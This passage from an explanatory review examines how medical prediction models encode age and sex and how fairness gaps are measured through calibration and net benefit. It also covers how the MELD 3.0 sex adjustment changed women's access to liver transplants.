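Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested how well a patient's age could be predicted from the internal features of chest X-ray models trained to detect disease. The predictions were off by an average of between 11 and 12 years, compared with 13.6 years when everyone was assigned the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to estimate age. The disease models had therefore picked up some information about age, but much less than the X-rays contain.

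A successful probe does not prove that the disease score depends on the attribute. Suppose a representation has two numbers, h₁ for fluid around the lungs and h₂ for breast tissue, and the disease score is 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can predict sex from h₂, but changing h₂ has no effect on the score. Even networks that have never learned about disease can encode sex. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, fed chest X-rays to DINOv2, a network pretrained on general images, and a probe predicted sex from its representation with an AUC of 0.98. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, considered it unclear how to establish that a model uses what it encodes.

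Brown and colleagues tested whether a network's errors change with the amount of age information it encodes. They gave each network a second task, predicting age, and rewarded or penalised success at it to different degrees. This produced 125 models for detecting fluid around the lungs, with varying amounts of age information in their representations. They repeated the experiment on training data they had altered so that patients with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without, and on data in which they had balanced the ages.

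Models that encoded age less had clearly smaller gaps in error rates between ages when the training data exaggerated the age difference, but the strength of encoding made no difference when ages were balanced. Among models that encoded age about equally well, and so would have given the same result on a probe, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the exaggerated data.

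The same test can also indicate that encoding an attribute is not the cause of a performance gap. Brown and colleagues' skin model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, who have it less often. But varying how much age information the model encoded did not systematically change the gap, so something else probably caused it.

### A study of 3,456 X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of encoding and fairness, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. It first appeared as a preprint in December 2023, titled *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, and then in a journal in June 2024. In the published version, they trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four prediction tasks, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race),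 six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. Five other X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, represented new hospitals.

Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the more dangerous kind of error, which is the share of cases the model misses for a specific disease, or the share of ill patients it calls healthy for the label "no finding". Gaps between patients aged 18–40 and 80–100 reached 30 percentage points. The preprint also reports that the gap for retinal photographs was 43 points between younger and older patients and 3 points between the sexes. The gaps for skin images were below 2 points.

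Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. This correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models rely on shortcuts, which are correlations in the data that have no clinical basis.

Different base rates could produce the same correlation without any shortcut. Suppose each of the 2,000 people in the example has an image from which a network can identify sex correctly 80% of the time. Someone with a high marker then has a predicted risk of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 27% if the network identifies them as male and 18% if it identifies them as female, so only those identified as male exceed the 20% threshold.

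| How often the image reveals sex correctly | Sensitivity at 20%, men / women | O:E ratio, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 75% / 75% | 1.33 / 0.67 |
| 80% | 60% / 15% | 1.19 / 0.76 |
| 100% | 75% / 0% | 1.00 / 1.00 |

As the network gets better at identifying sex, which it is not given as an input, its calibration improves for both sexes and the gap in sensitivity grows from 0 to 45 to 75 points. Yang and colleagues' data fit this pattern. Disease rates differed between most of their groups, and for "no finding", models with smaller error gaps had larger calibration gaps (correlation −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex). The correlation between encoding and error gaps therefore cannot distinguish harmful shortcuts from accurate use of different base rates.

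#### Removing the encoding, at home and elsewhere

Some of the six training methods remove demographic information. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the disease model's representation, and the disease model is penalised whenever the second network succeeds. This worked on new patients from the Boston hospital. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in missed cases between the youngest and oldest groups, and several methods closed it with little change in AUC.

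At other hospitals the results were inconsistent. For fluid around the lungs and age, models with small gaps in Boston also had small gaps elsewhere (correlation 0.98). But in five of 16 combinations of task and attribute the correlation was negative, so the models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the new gap into parts:

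gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

One model trained on Stanford X-rays wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy about equally often at Stanford. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Closing the gap at the original hospital does not control how much each group's error rate changes at a new one. Those changes depend on how patients, equipment and labels differ at the new hospital, and on whether those differences affect one group more.

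Removing demographic information still seemed to help on average. Across 42 combinations of data set, task and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the evidence. A rank test on 42 combinations cannot produce values that small, so they presumably come from the 1,000 random resamples of those combinations.

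### Disagreement in 2026

Later studies disagree about whether encoded attributes cause the gaps. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied foundation models, large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks. Using 230,697 X-rays, they subtracted the part of each representation that a linear model could predict from an attribute, retrained the disease classifier and measured how far its AUC fell.

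A probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the AUC for disease by less than 0.001. Removing age lowered it by 0.012. Removing heart failure lowered it by 0.018, although a probe predicted heart failure with an AUC of only 0.774. The classifiers relied most on attributes associated with the disease they were predicting. Age is associated with an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, while sex has little association with most of the findings tested.

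Kim and colleagues then removed age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat together. The AUC fell by 0.026, but the gaps in AUC between the sexes and between age groups stayed the same on average. Yang and colleagues measured different gaps, so this result does not necessarily contradict theirs. Shifting all of one sex's scores by the same amount affects that sex's error rates but not its AUC, so Kim and colleagues' test could not detect the removal of such a shift.

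Other evidence suggests that most sex gaps are of this kind. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models by comparing patients within the same hospitals. When the results were averaged across hospitals, no model's AUC differed significantly between women and men, but more than 100 models had significantly different false-positive rates. Across age groups, AUC differed significantly for 64 models and false-positive rates for 116. Setting a different threshold for each age group could therefore correct only part of the age gap, because many models also rank patients less accurately in some age groups than in others.

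Askari and Golnari found that removing demographic information does help, at least for age. They erased the age, sex and race information that a linear model could read from two foundation models' representations of Stanford X-rays, then compared each age group with the largest one on how often the classifiers called ill patients healthy.

| Gap from the largest age group (percentage points) | Before erasure | After erasure |
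|---|---|---|
| Under 40, BiomedCLIP | +16.7 | +5.4 |
| Under 40, RAD-DINO | +13.6 | +10.1 |
| 80 and over, BiomedCLIP | −2.7 | +3.5 |

The overall AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. Base rates could explain both changes for BiomedCLIP. If young people's X-rays are more often normal, a model that can infer age will call more of their X-rays normal, including some that show disease. Erasing age removes this tendency, but also the information that made the model more likely to flag disease in the very old. The gap between the sexes was near zero before and after erasure, although sex was the easiest attribute to read.

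These results partly support Yang and colleagues, but the intervals are based on three training runs, and a second X-ray collection showed a different pattern of gaps. Erasure was also incomplete, since a more flexible probe still predicted sex from RAD-DINO features with an AUC of 0.994.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found no consistent link between how strongly a network encodes a demographic attribute and the gaps in AUC between subgroups. Their clearest example is race, which the early layers of the network they studied encoded most weakly, even though those layers produced the largest gaps. Sex is a less clear example because every layer encoded it almost perfectly, and they did not compare age groups.

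### An ECG model that lost accuracy with age

In *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023) trained a network on Stanford patients' ECGs to predict heart failure within five years. The data came from 290,252 patients, and the main model's only input was the ECG. Its AUC was 0.80 in patients aged up to 40 and 0.66 in those over 80, while the rate of heart failure rose from 8.7% to 35.6%. The AUC was almost the same for women (0.78) and men (0.77).

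An AUC can therefore fall steeply with age even in a model without age as an input. Kaur and colleagues also trained versions with age, sex and race or ethnicity as inputs, separately and together. They supplied these attributes alongside the tracing or added them to the representation later. Neither approach significantly improved performance in any subgroup defined by race and age.

This does not prove that age played no part, because the network could have inferred age from the tracing, in which case adding the patient's exact age may change little. In a more informative experiment, Kaur and colleagues trained a separate network for each age group, so the one for patients over 80, for example, could gain little from age. The differences between age groups did not shrink, but each network had less training data, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

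Kaur and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that tracings from healthy and diseased hearts differ more clearly in young people. As this would predict, the model's predictions for healthy and diseased hearts overlapped more at older ages. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) similarly suggests that its model's performance declined with age because irregular rhythms and slow conduction become more common and obscure subtle signs of disease. But the decline was not steady, since the AUC was higher at ages 50–64 than under 50 for four of the five outcomes in the paper's table.

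Using demographic information also does not always produce a steep decline in AUC with age. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) reports AUCs above 90% in all age groups from 10 to 90. Its task differed from the Stanford model's, so the comparison is loose. Still, an auditor who finds that AUC falls with age in a model that uses age as an input, as in the Boston intensive-care unit, cannot assume that the input caused the decline.

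### Using the attribute deliberately

In *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that suppressing age, sex or skin type discards useful diagnostic information. For example, they note that men are twice as likely as women to develop basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Their system, FairMoE, replaces each layer of an image network with several parallel versions called experts, one per group. A small router network selects an expert for each image at each layer.

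During training, the system uses group labels to push the router toward sending each group's images to a separate expert. The choice remains partly random, so an image from someone near the boundary between two groups can train both experts. This matters for age, where a cutoff of 55 would otherwise put a 54-year-old and a 56-year-old in separate groups. The router's only input is the image, so a clinic would not need to enter the patient's age.

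Xu and colleagues tested the system on 25,331 skin images with eight possible diagnoses. The F1 score in the table combines precision and sensitivity, and higher is better. The last column measures differences in error rates between the age groups, and lower is better.

| Method | F1, aged 55 or under | F1, over 55 | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.687 | 0.766 | 0.078 |
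| Pruning parts linked to disparities | 0.683 | 0.761 | 0.068 |
| Reducing numerical precision | 0.676 | 0.755 | 0.060 |
| Separate classifiers on a shared network | 0.689 | 0.766 | 0.051 |
| FairMoE | 0.725 | 0.788 | 0.046 |

Pruning and reduced precision narrowed the difference in error rates between the two age groups but slightly lowered accuracy in both. FairMoE improved accuracy in both and had the smallest difference. In a second data set, divided by skin type, FairMoE also improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap in sensitivity widened from 4.3 to 5.7 points.

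The gains may not all come from using age. FairMoE has two versions of each layer, which gives it many more parameters than the standard network, and its performance rose as the researchers converted more layers to this design. They did not compare it with an equally large network trained without group labels. They also did not report calibration, so it is unclear whether predicted risks became more accurate for either age group.

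### What leaving the attribute out achieves

An image model that isn't given age or sex meets the formal definition of fairness through unawareness, but it can make the same predictions as one that is given them. It can also learn the same errors from biased records if the images reveal the group, as networks did in Jones and colleagues' experiment with deliberately mislabelled images. Whether it does so depends on how much the attribute helps to predict the recorded outcome. In the 2026 X-ray studies, age helped noticeably, but sex hardly helped.

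This also weakens the comparison between models trained with and without an attribute. If the model trained without age can infer it from the image, the two models will perform similarly even when both rely heavily on age. A better comparison is with a model from which developers have erased age information, though current methods leave some of it behind.

An explicit input is easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can change the recorded sex and run the model again, whereas an X-ray has no sex field to edit.

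## Evaluations that count clinical consequences

Hospitals use risk predictions to decide whom to test or treat. Chakradeo and colleagues warn that unequal performance can lead to unequal outcomes, whether biology or bias causes it. Some researchers therefore ask how much good a model's decisions do in each group, instead of whether its accuracy is equal. Their usual measure is net benefit, introduced in the first section:

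net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n people, and t is the threshold. The weight t/(1 − t) follows from the choice of threshold. Suppose finding a case does good B, and testing a healthy person does harm H. Testing someone with risk p then does pB − (1 − p)H of net good on average. Doctors who test only people with a risk above t must think the expected good and harm are equal at t, so H/B = t/(1 − t). If they set the threshold at 20%, they judge that an unneeded test does a quarter as much harm as finding a case does good.

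### Net benefit in the two-sex example

At 20%, the aware model flags the 500 men with a high marker, and the blind model flags the 500 women with a high marker as well. With the recorded cases, the net benefit is:

- men, either model: 150/1,000 − (350/1,000) × 0.25 = 0.0625
- women, aware model: 0, because it flags no women
- women, blind model: 75/1,000 − (425/1,000) × 0.25 = −0.031

The blind model has equal sensitivity for both sexes, but its tests do women more harm than good on average. It finds 75 cases among women, while the harm from its 425 unneeded tests equals the benefit of finding 106, so testing no women would be better than using the model.

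At other thresholds, leaving sex out can hurt men instead. The next table gives net benefit per 1,000 people of each sex.

| Threshold | Men, aware | Men, blind | Women, aware | Women, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 102 | 102 | 17 | 17 |
| 20% | 63 | 63 | 0 | −31 |
| 25% | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 25% threshold, the blind model flags nobody, because its highest prediction is 22.5%. All 200 men with the disease then go untested, including the 150 whom the aware model would flag. At a 12% threshold, both models flag the same people. Statisticians plot net benefit against the threshold in a decision curve, which helps when doctors or patients disagree about the risk at which to act.

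The aware model's net benefit at the 20% threshold is 63 for men and 0 for women. No woman in the example has a recorded risk as high as 20%, so no model using the same inputs could achieve a positive net benefit for women. The gap is therefore not evidence that the model serves women poorly. Net benefit can compare two models within a group, but it is a poor way to compare groups.

### Calibration at the treatment threshold

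American guidelines use the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke to decide who should consider statins, which lower cholesterol. Their main thresholds are 7.5% and 20%. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain that the same threshold gives every group its highest net benefit if the model is calibrated in every group and treatment does the same good and harm to people at the same risk.

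A model that is miscalibrated for one group in effect gives that group a different threshold. If a model is accurate for men but overestimates women's risk by half, a woman with a true risk of 5% gets a prediction of 7.5%. Doctors following the guideline would then consider statins for women at a true risk of 5% and for men at 7.5%. Errors far from the threshold matter less, since a woman with a true risk of 12% is above it whether the model predicts 12% or 18%. An auditor therefore needs to check calibration near the threshold, because a group's overall O:E ratio can be 1 even when the predictions there are wrong.

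#### Pooled, separate and constrained statin models

Pfohl and colleagues tested whether special training methods would lead to better decisions. They used insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 who had no history of heart disease or statin use. The estimated ten-year risk was 10.5% in women and 12.0% in men. The inputs included age in five-year bands, sex, race and ethnicity. The researchers compared:

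- one pooled model for everyone
- a separate model for each group
- models with a penalty for differences in AUC or log loss between groups
- models trained to do as well as possible in whichever group had the worst results

To calculate net benefit, Pfohl and colleagues assumed that statins reduce everyone's risk by 27.5% and cause everyone the same harm. At a given threshold t, their version equals ordinary net benefit multiplied by 0.275 × (1 − t), so it ranks models in the same order.

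No method consistently gave more net benefit than the pooled model. Separate models for each group, and some models trained for the worst-off group, sometimes did slightly better because they were better calibrated at the threshold. When the researchers adjusted each model's threshold to correct for miscalibration, no method beat the pooled model for women, men or any other group. A hospital could therefore have gained as much by recalibrating the pooled model.

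In a second experiment, the researchers penalised differences in error rates between groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex, to push the model towards separation. A small penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the original model had slightly overestimated risk. A large penalty equalised the error rates but pulled all predictions towards the average, so they were too high for people at low risk and too low for people at high risk. Net benefit fell in every group, mostly because of this miscalibration. Adjusting the thresholds recovered much of the loss, but the error rates then differed between groups at least as much as they had without any penalty.

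These results support calibration over equal error rates as a goal, with two limits. Pfohl and colleagues did not train a version without age or sex, or compare age groups, so the study does not show what the two inputs contributed. The outcomes are also uncertain, because about 82% of patients died, started a statin or left the database before they had either an event or ten years of follow-up. The researchers gave extra weight to similar patients with complete records, which works only if the records capture why the others dropped out. Doctors may well have started statins in patients who worried them for reasons not in the records.

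Calibration alone also doesn't show whether a model benefits a group. A model that ignored the marker and gave all 1,000 men in the example a risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated for men. At the 20% threshold it would flag all of them, for a net benefit of zero instead of 63 per 1,000. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a calibrated model can predict poorly for some groups, and that judging it by calibration misses the benefit a better model would bring.

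### Subgroup net benefit

If doctors treat nobody, ordinary net benefit is zero in every group, even though a group with more disease is worse off. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, add each group's disease burden to the formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here π is the share of the group that has the disease or will develop it. λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents, which the researchers estimate from the relative risk reduction in earlier studies. A group scores 1 if nobody has the disease and nobody gets unneeded treatment, and 0 if everybody has the disease and nobody gets treatment. Comparing the groups' scores before and after a hospital introduces a model shows whether the gap between them has narrowed.

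The researchers tested the idea on UK Biobank participants aged 40 to 70. Age and sex were candidate inputs in all their models, but they compared groups defined by ethnicity and level of deprivation, so the results apply to age and sex subgroups only by analogy.

One set of models predicted type 2 diabetes within five years, to decide who should join a diet and exercise programme. The threshold was 15% and λ was 0.58. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people.

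| Group | Developed diabetes | Nobody treated | Model with ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The group with the most diabetes gained the most, and the gap between white and Asian participants shrank from 421 to 373 (a reduction of 48, 95% CI 32 to 66). Without ethnicity as an input, the model underestimated risk in Asian participants, and their score was 32 lower (95% CI 16 to 49). More than half of their gain therefore depended on including ethnicity. Leaving out sex would harm the sex at higher risk in the same way if the other inputs did not account for the difference in risk.

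The other models were used to select people for lung cancer scans, with a threshold of 1.5% and λ of 0.20. Adding a measure of deprivation made no meaningful difference, perhaps because smoking history and the other inputs already captured most of the extra risk. The most deprived fifth of participants gained 5.0 per 10,000, more than any other fifth, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 42 to 38.

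In a summary of the paper's published version (December 2025), Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues argue that a model that benefits groups in worse health more narrows the gaps between groups, and can make the system fairer even if it is not perfectly equal. The arithmetic is sound, but the sizes of the reductions depend on λ. The diabetes result also assumes that the programme works equally well in every ethnic group and that people who are offered it take part.

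#### A gap can narrow because one group loses

The size of the gap alone is also a poor guide. Suppose treatment in the two-sex example prevents half of the disease's harm, so λ is 0.5.

| Subgroup net benefit per 1,000 at a 20% threshold | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested | 800 | 900 | 100 |
| Aware model | 831 | 900 | 69 |
| Blind model | 831 | 884 | 53 |

The blind model narrows the gap more only because it harms women. Men, the worse-off group, do equally well with either model. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated offering the diabetes programme to a random 5% of people. The gap between white and Asian participants shrank by 25, but both groups ended up worse off than with no programme. The researchers therefore aim to raise the score of the worst-off group rather than simply reduce the gap. If there is enough treatment for everyone,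 this aim does not conflict with raising overall benefit, because a hospital can use whichever model works best in each group.

### Three calculators and their care guidelines

Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators*, looked at what happened to patients whom a score would have classed as low risk. They applied three scores and the matching guidelines to Stanford patient records:

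- MELD predicts death from severe liver disease. Patients who score below 15 have the lowest priority for a transplant.
- CHA₂DS₂-VASc predicts stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. Patients with low scores do not receive a recommendation for anticoagulants, which prevent clots.
- sPESI predicts death within 30 days of a clot in the lung. Doctors may consider early discharge for patients who score 0.

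Of the three, only CHA₂DS₂-VASc uses sex as an input. It also uses age, but the study compared results only by sex and by race or ethnicity.

MELD ranked women less accurately than men, with a C-index of 0.77 against 0.82. Among patients who scored below 15, 2.07% of women died (95% CI 0.78% to 3.64%), compared with 1.21% of men (95% CI 0.45% to 2.08%). Yoo and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with intervals that overlap so much. They may have treated their 1,000 random resamples as separate observations. The figures are consistent with MELD underestimating women's risk, but they do not establish that it does.

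For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the pattern was reversed. The C-index was 0.69 for women and 0.65 for men. Every woman gets one point for her sex, so a woman who scored 1 had no other risk factor, unlike a man who scored 1. The 2014 guideline set the same threshold for both sexes, and no woman below it had a stroke. The 2020 guideline raised the threshold for women by one point, cancelling the point for sex. Under that guideline, women without a recommendation for anticoagulants had fewer strokes than men without one (1.91% of the women had a stroke). For sPESI, the C-index did not differ significantly between women and men.

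Better ranking does not guarantee better results under a guideline. The clearest example in the study by Yoo and colleagues concerns ethnicity rather than sex. CHA₂DS₂-VASc ranked Hispanic patients more accurately than any other group, but under the 2014 guideline, Hispanic patients who were not recommended anticoagulants had the highest stroke rate, at 3.30%. Those who scored 1, just below the threshold, had an unusually high risk. Under the 2020 guideline, the stroke rate among Hispanic patients without a recommendation fell to 1.78%, among the lowest. Yoo and colleagues recommend repeating a fairness assessment whenever a guideline changes, even if the score stays the same.

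The results come from only two hospitals, and the patients with atrial fibrillation were unusual because 93% had diabetes, compared with 17% of the patients whose data were used to develop the score. The study also counts only the harm of too little treatment. In the two-sex example, 10% of the women the aware model doesn't flag have the disease, compared with 5% for the blind model. The blind model looks better for women by this measure, which leaves out the 425 unneeded tests.

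### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit is only as reliable as the recorded outcome. In the version of the example where doctors miss half of women's cases, the blind model's net benefit for women is −31 when calculated from recorded outcomes, but its true value is +63. Pfohl and colleagues assume that any errors in the outcome are the same in every group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues say their method does not account for measurement errors that differ between groups.

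The usual calculation also applies one trade-off to everyone. An 80-year-old may bleed more easily on an anticoagulant than a 50-year-old, and may have fewer years to benefit. A threshold that suits the younger patient could then be too low for the older one, even if the model predicts both risks correctly. Subgroup net benefit allows a different threshold and λ for each group, but someone has to estimate them, and trials may include too few very old patients to estimate them well. With an accurate aware model, a hospital can at least apply whatever threshold it chooses. If missing the disease harmed women more than men and justified a 12% threshold for women, the aware model would flag the women with a high marker.

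Net benefit does not determine who should benefit when treatment is scarce. Suppose the hospital in the example can test only 250 of the 2,000 people. With the aware model, it would test only men with a high marker and find about 75 cases. With the blind model, it would choose at random among everyone with a high marker and find about 56 cases, 37 or 38 in men and 19 in women. The aware model has the higher net benefit, but no woman would be tested. The hospital would still have to decide whether it is fair to miss twice as many cases in men to find 19 in women.

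Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues faced this choice in their lung cancer study when they limited scans to 3% of people. A health service could vary the thresholds to raise the score of the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 per 10,000, while lowering the score of the whole population by at most 0.8 per 10,000. They present the options as a curve and leave the choice to decision makers.

The sacrifice there was small, and many people would accept it to help a deprived group. The same reasoning applies less clearly to age. Most diseases become more common with age even when everyone receives equally good care, so older people will usually have the lowest subgroup net benefit. A rule that always favours the group with the lowest net benefit would then give scarce treatment to the oldest patients first, whether or not anyone had treated them unfairly.

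## Clinical scores that gained or lost sex as an input

Two widely used clinical scores recently changed in opposite directions. The American score that ranks patients for liver transplants gained sex as an input in July 2023, and European guidelines endorsed a version of a stroke score without sex in 2024. Both scores are short formulas with fixed weights, not machine learning models, so a more flexible model might respond differently to the same change. For the liver score, researchers can compare what happened to women and men before and after the change. For the stroke score, they have so far mostly recalculated scores for patients treated while the old version was in use.

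### How a score without sex underrated women

MELD ranks liver transplant candidates aged 12 and over by their risk of dying within 90 days, and those with higher scores are generally offered a liver first. The United States adopted it in 2002 and added blood sodium in 2016. That version, MELD-Na, also used bilirubin, INR (a measure of blood clotting), and creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. Women tend to have less muscle, so a woman usually has less creatinine in her blood than a man with equally poor kidney function, and MELD-Na therefore gave her a lower score.

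*Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022), the proposal that led to the new score, cites an estimate that women received 1 to 2.4 fewer points than men with similar kidney function. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* shows the same problem in German data. Among transplant recipients not on dialysis, women had lower creatinine than men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL) but worse estimated kidney function (52 against 69 mL/min). The usual formulas for estimating kidney function adjust for sex, so this comparison is not fully independent evidence.

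Researchers found the problem by comparing outcomes for women and men on the waiting list. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, women's transplant rate was 9% lower than men's before MELD and 14% lower under it. Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022) describes a study in which women were 8.6% more likely to die waiting and 14.4% less likely to receive a liver from a deceased donor. Adjusting for body size reduced the 14.4% gap to 8.4%, and adjusting for creatinine reduced it to 4.7%. Patients with liver cancer, who are more often men, also received too many extra points, which added to the disparity.

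Comparing the C-index between the sexes could have missed the creatinine problem, because low creatinine lowers most women's scores by a similar amount and so hardly changes their ranking relative to each other. An auditor would find the error only by comparing women with men who have the same score, or by looking at who receives the livers.

### What MELD 3.0 added

The new formula, MELD 3.0, adds sex and albumin, a blood protein made by the liver:

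MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

Creatinine below 1.0 counts as 1.0, and anything above 3.0 now counts as 3.0 (the old limit was 4.0).

A fixed number of points can correct a proportional error because the formula uses the logarithm of creatinine. If women's creatinine must be multiplied by k to be comparable with men's, every woman with normal albumin and a creatinine between the formula's two limits loses 11.14 × ln(k) points. The 1.33 points correspond to a k of 1.13. The German researchers' correction raised women's median creatinine from 0.94 to 1.19, a k of 1.27, which would be worth 2.6 points. Women on dialysis also receive the 1.33 points, although they don't need the correction because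 the formula sets their creatinine to 3.0, as it does for men on dialysis. The developers fitted the 1.33 points to deaths on the waiting list, not to kidney tests, so the number is an average over women whose creatinine is misleading to different degrees.

Muscle mass would have been a more direct input, but the committee responsible for the score did not consider it an objective or widely available measurement. The committee also considered height. Women shorter than 167.6 cm had a higher risk of death than short or tall men. Short men were less likely than tall men to get a transplant but no more likely to die. The committee concluded that sex was more closely related to death, and height to getting a liver. It chose sex because MELD predicts death. Some commenters objected that muscular women would gain points they did not need, while men with little muscle would gain none.

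MELD 3.0 ranked patients only slightly better than MELD-Na, with a C-statistic of 0.869 against 0.862, but the changes by sex were larger. Of the 221 women who died in the test data, a net 15% moved into a higher score category, compared with 4% of the men who died. But a net 16% of all women also moved up, so the women who died were no more likely to move up than other women. This is what one would expect from adding a constant to every woman's score, although some of the women who died may already have been in the top category and unable to move up.

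### Transplants and deaths after July 2023

*Liver Transplant Rates Have Equalized between Males and Females with MELD 3.0* (Kwong, Schladt and colleagues) reported that in the six months after the change to MELD 3.0, women's transplant rate rose from 93 to 106 per 100 person-years, while men's fell from 104 to 101. *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) gives the official one-year figures.

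| Per 100 person-years of waiting | Women, year before | Women, year after | Men, year before | Men, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants from deceased donors | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Deaths, or removals because the patient was too sick | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |

Women's transplant rate rose by 42% after the introduction of MELD 3.0, but not all of that was due to the new score, because men's rose by 18%. A difference-in-differences analysis uses the change among men to estimate how women's rate would have changed without the new score. Dividing the women's ratio of new to old rates by the men's (1.423 / 1.179) gives 1.207, so women's rate rose by about 21% relative to men's. MELD 3.0 explains this relative increase only if the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same proportion.

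Whether fewer women died depends on the measure. In AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (2024), a press release from the American liver disease association, the share of newly listed patients who died or became too sick within 90 days fell from 14.4% to 9.1% for women and from 9.9% to 7.7% for men. In the official figures, the rate per year of waiting did not fall for either sex. The share can fall without the rate falling because patients who get a liver sooner spend less time at risk on the list. From Plasencia's counts, the share of all women on the list who died or became too sick fell from 8.8% to 7.7%, although their rate per year of waiting rose slightly.

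Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, judge the change a failure. Before it, 92.9% of women and 93.9% of men survived 180 days on the waiting list. Afterwards, the figures were 92.3% and 92.8%. Survival was still lower for women, but the gap narrowed from about 1.0 to 0.5 percentage points, with wide uncertainty. The analysis also stops following patients when they leave the list, even if they leave because they received a liver, so it misses most of the benefit that extra points could bring, which is to get women transplants sooner.

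The same study argues for adding age to MELD. Patients aged 65 and over had 3.5 times the death rate of those aged 18 to 35. The case is strong if MELD's only purpose is to predict death on the waiting list. But livers are scarce, so points for age would take livers from younger patients. Paulus and Kent consider the use of protected attributes contestable in decisions of this kind.

#### An early gain that faded

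*Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) is the most detailed analysis of access to transplant so far. It covers 60,159 adult candidates from February 2020 to September 2024 and applies a difference-in-differences design to nearly 10 million days of waiting. Before the change to MELD 3.0, women's odds of a transplant were 0.86 times men's (95% CI 0.84 to 0.89).

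When MELD 3.0 took effect, women's odds relative to men's rose by a factor of 1.36 (95% CI 1.16 to 1.60). Multiplying the earlier odds ratio of 0.86 by 1.36 gives 1.17, so women were briefly ahead. Three months in, the factor was 1.18 (95% CI 1.09 to 1.29), which would put the sexes about level. By the end of the study, the factor had fallen to 0.81.

Taken literally, 0.81 would mean that women ended up worse off relative to men than before the change. That is hard to reconcile with the official figures, which show a slightly higher transplant rate for women than for men over the first year. A fitted trend is also least certain in the last days of a study, and the model may measure the change against a continuation of earlier trends. The evidence is therefore stronger that the gain shrank than that it reversed.

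A backlog could explain part of why the gain faded. When the formula changed, all the women whom MELD-Na had ranked too low moved up at once. After many of them had received livers, only newly listed women would still benefit. This would shrink the gain but not turn it into a loss.

### What a sex term can repair when size is the problem

When Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates between women and men disappeared (odds ratio 1.01, 95% CI 0.98 to 1.05). Many donated livers are too large for a small patient, so a short woman or man can be near the top of the list and still have to wait for one that fits. Among candidates under 166 cm, women's odds of a transplant were not clearly different from men's (0.97, 95% CI 0.92 to 1.03).

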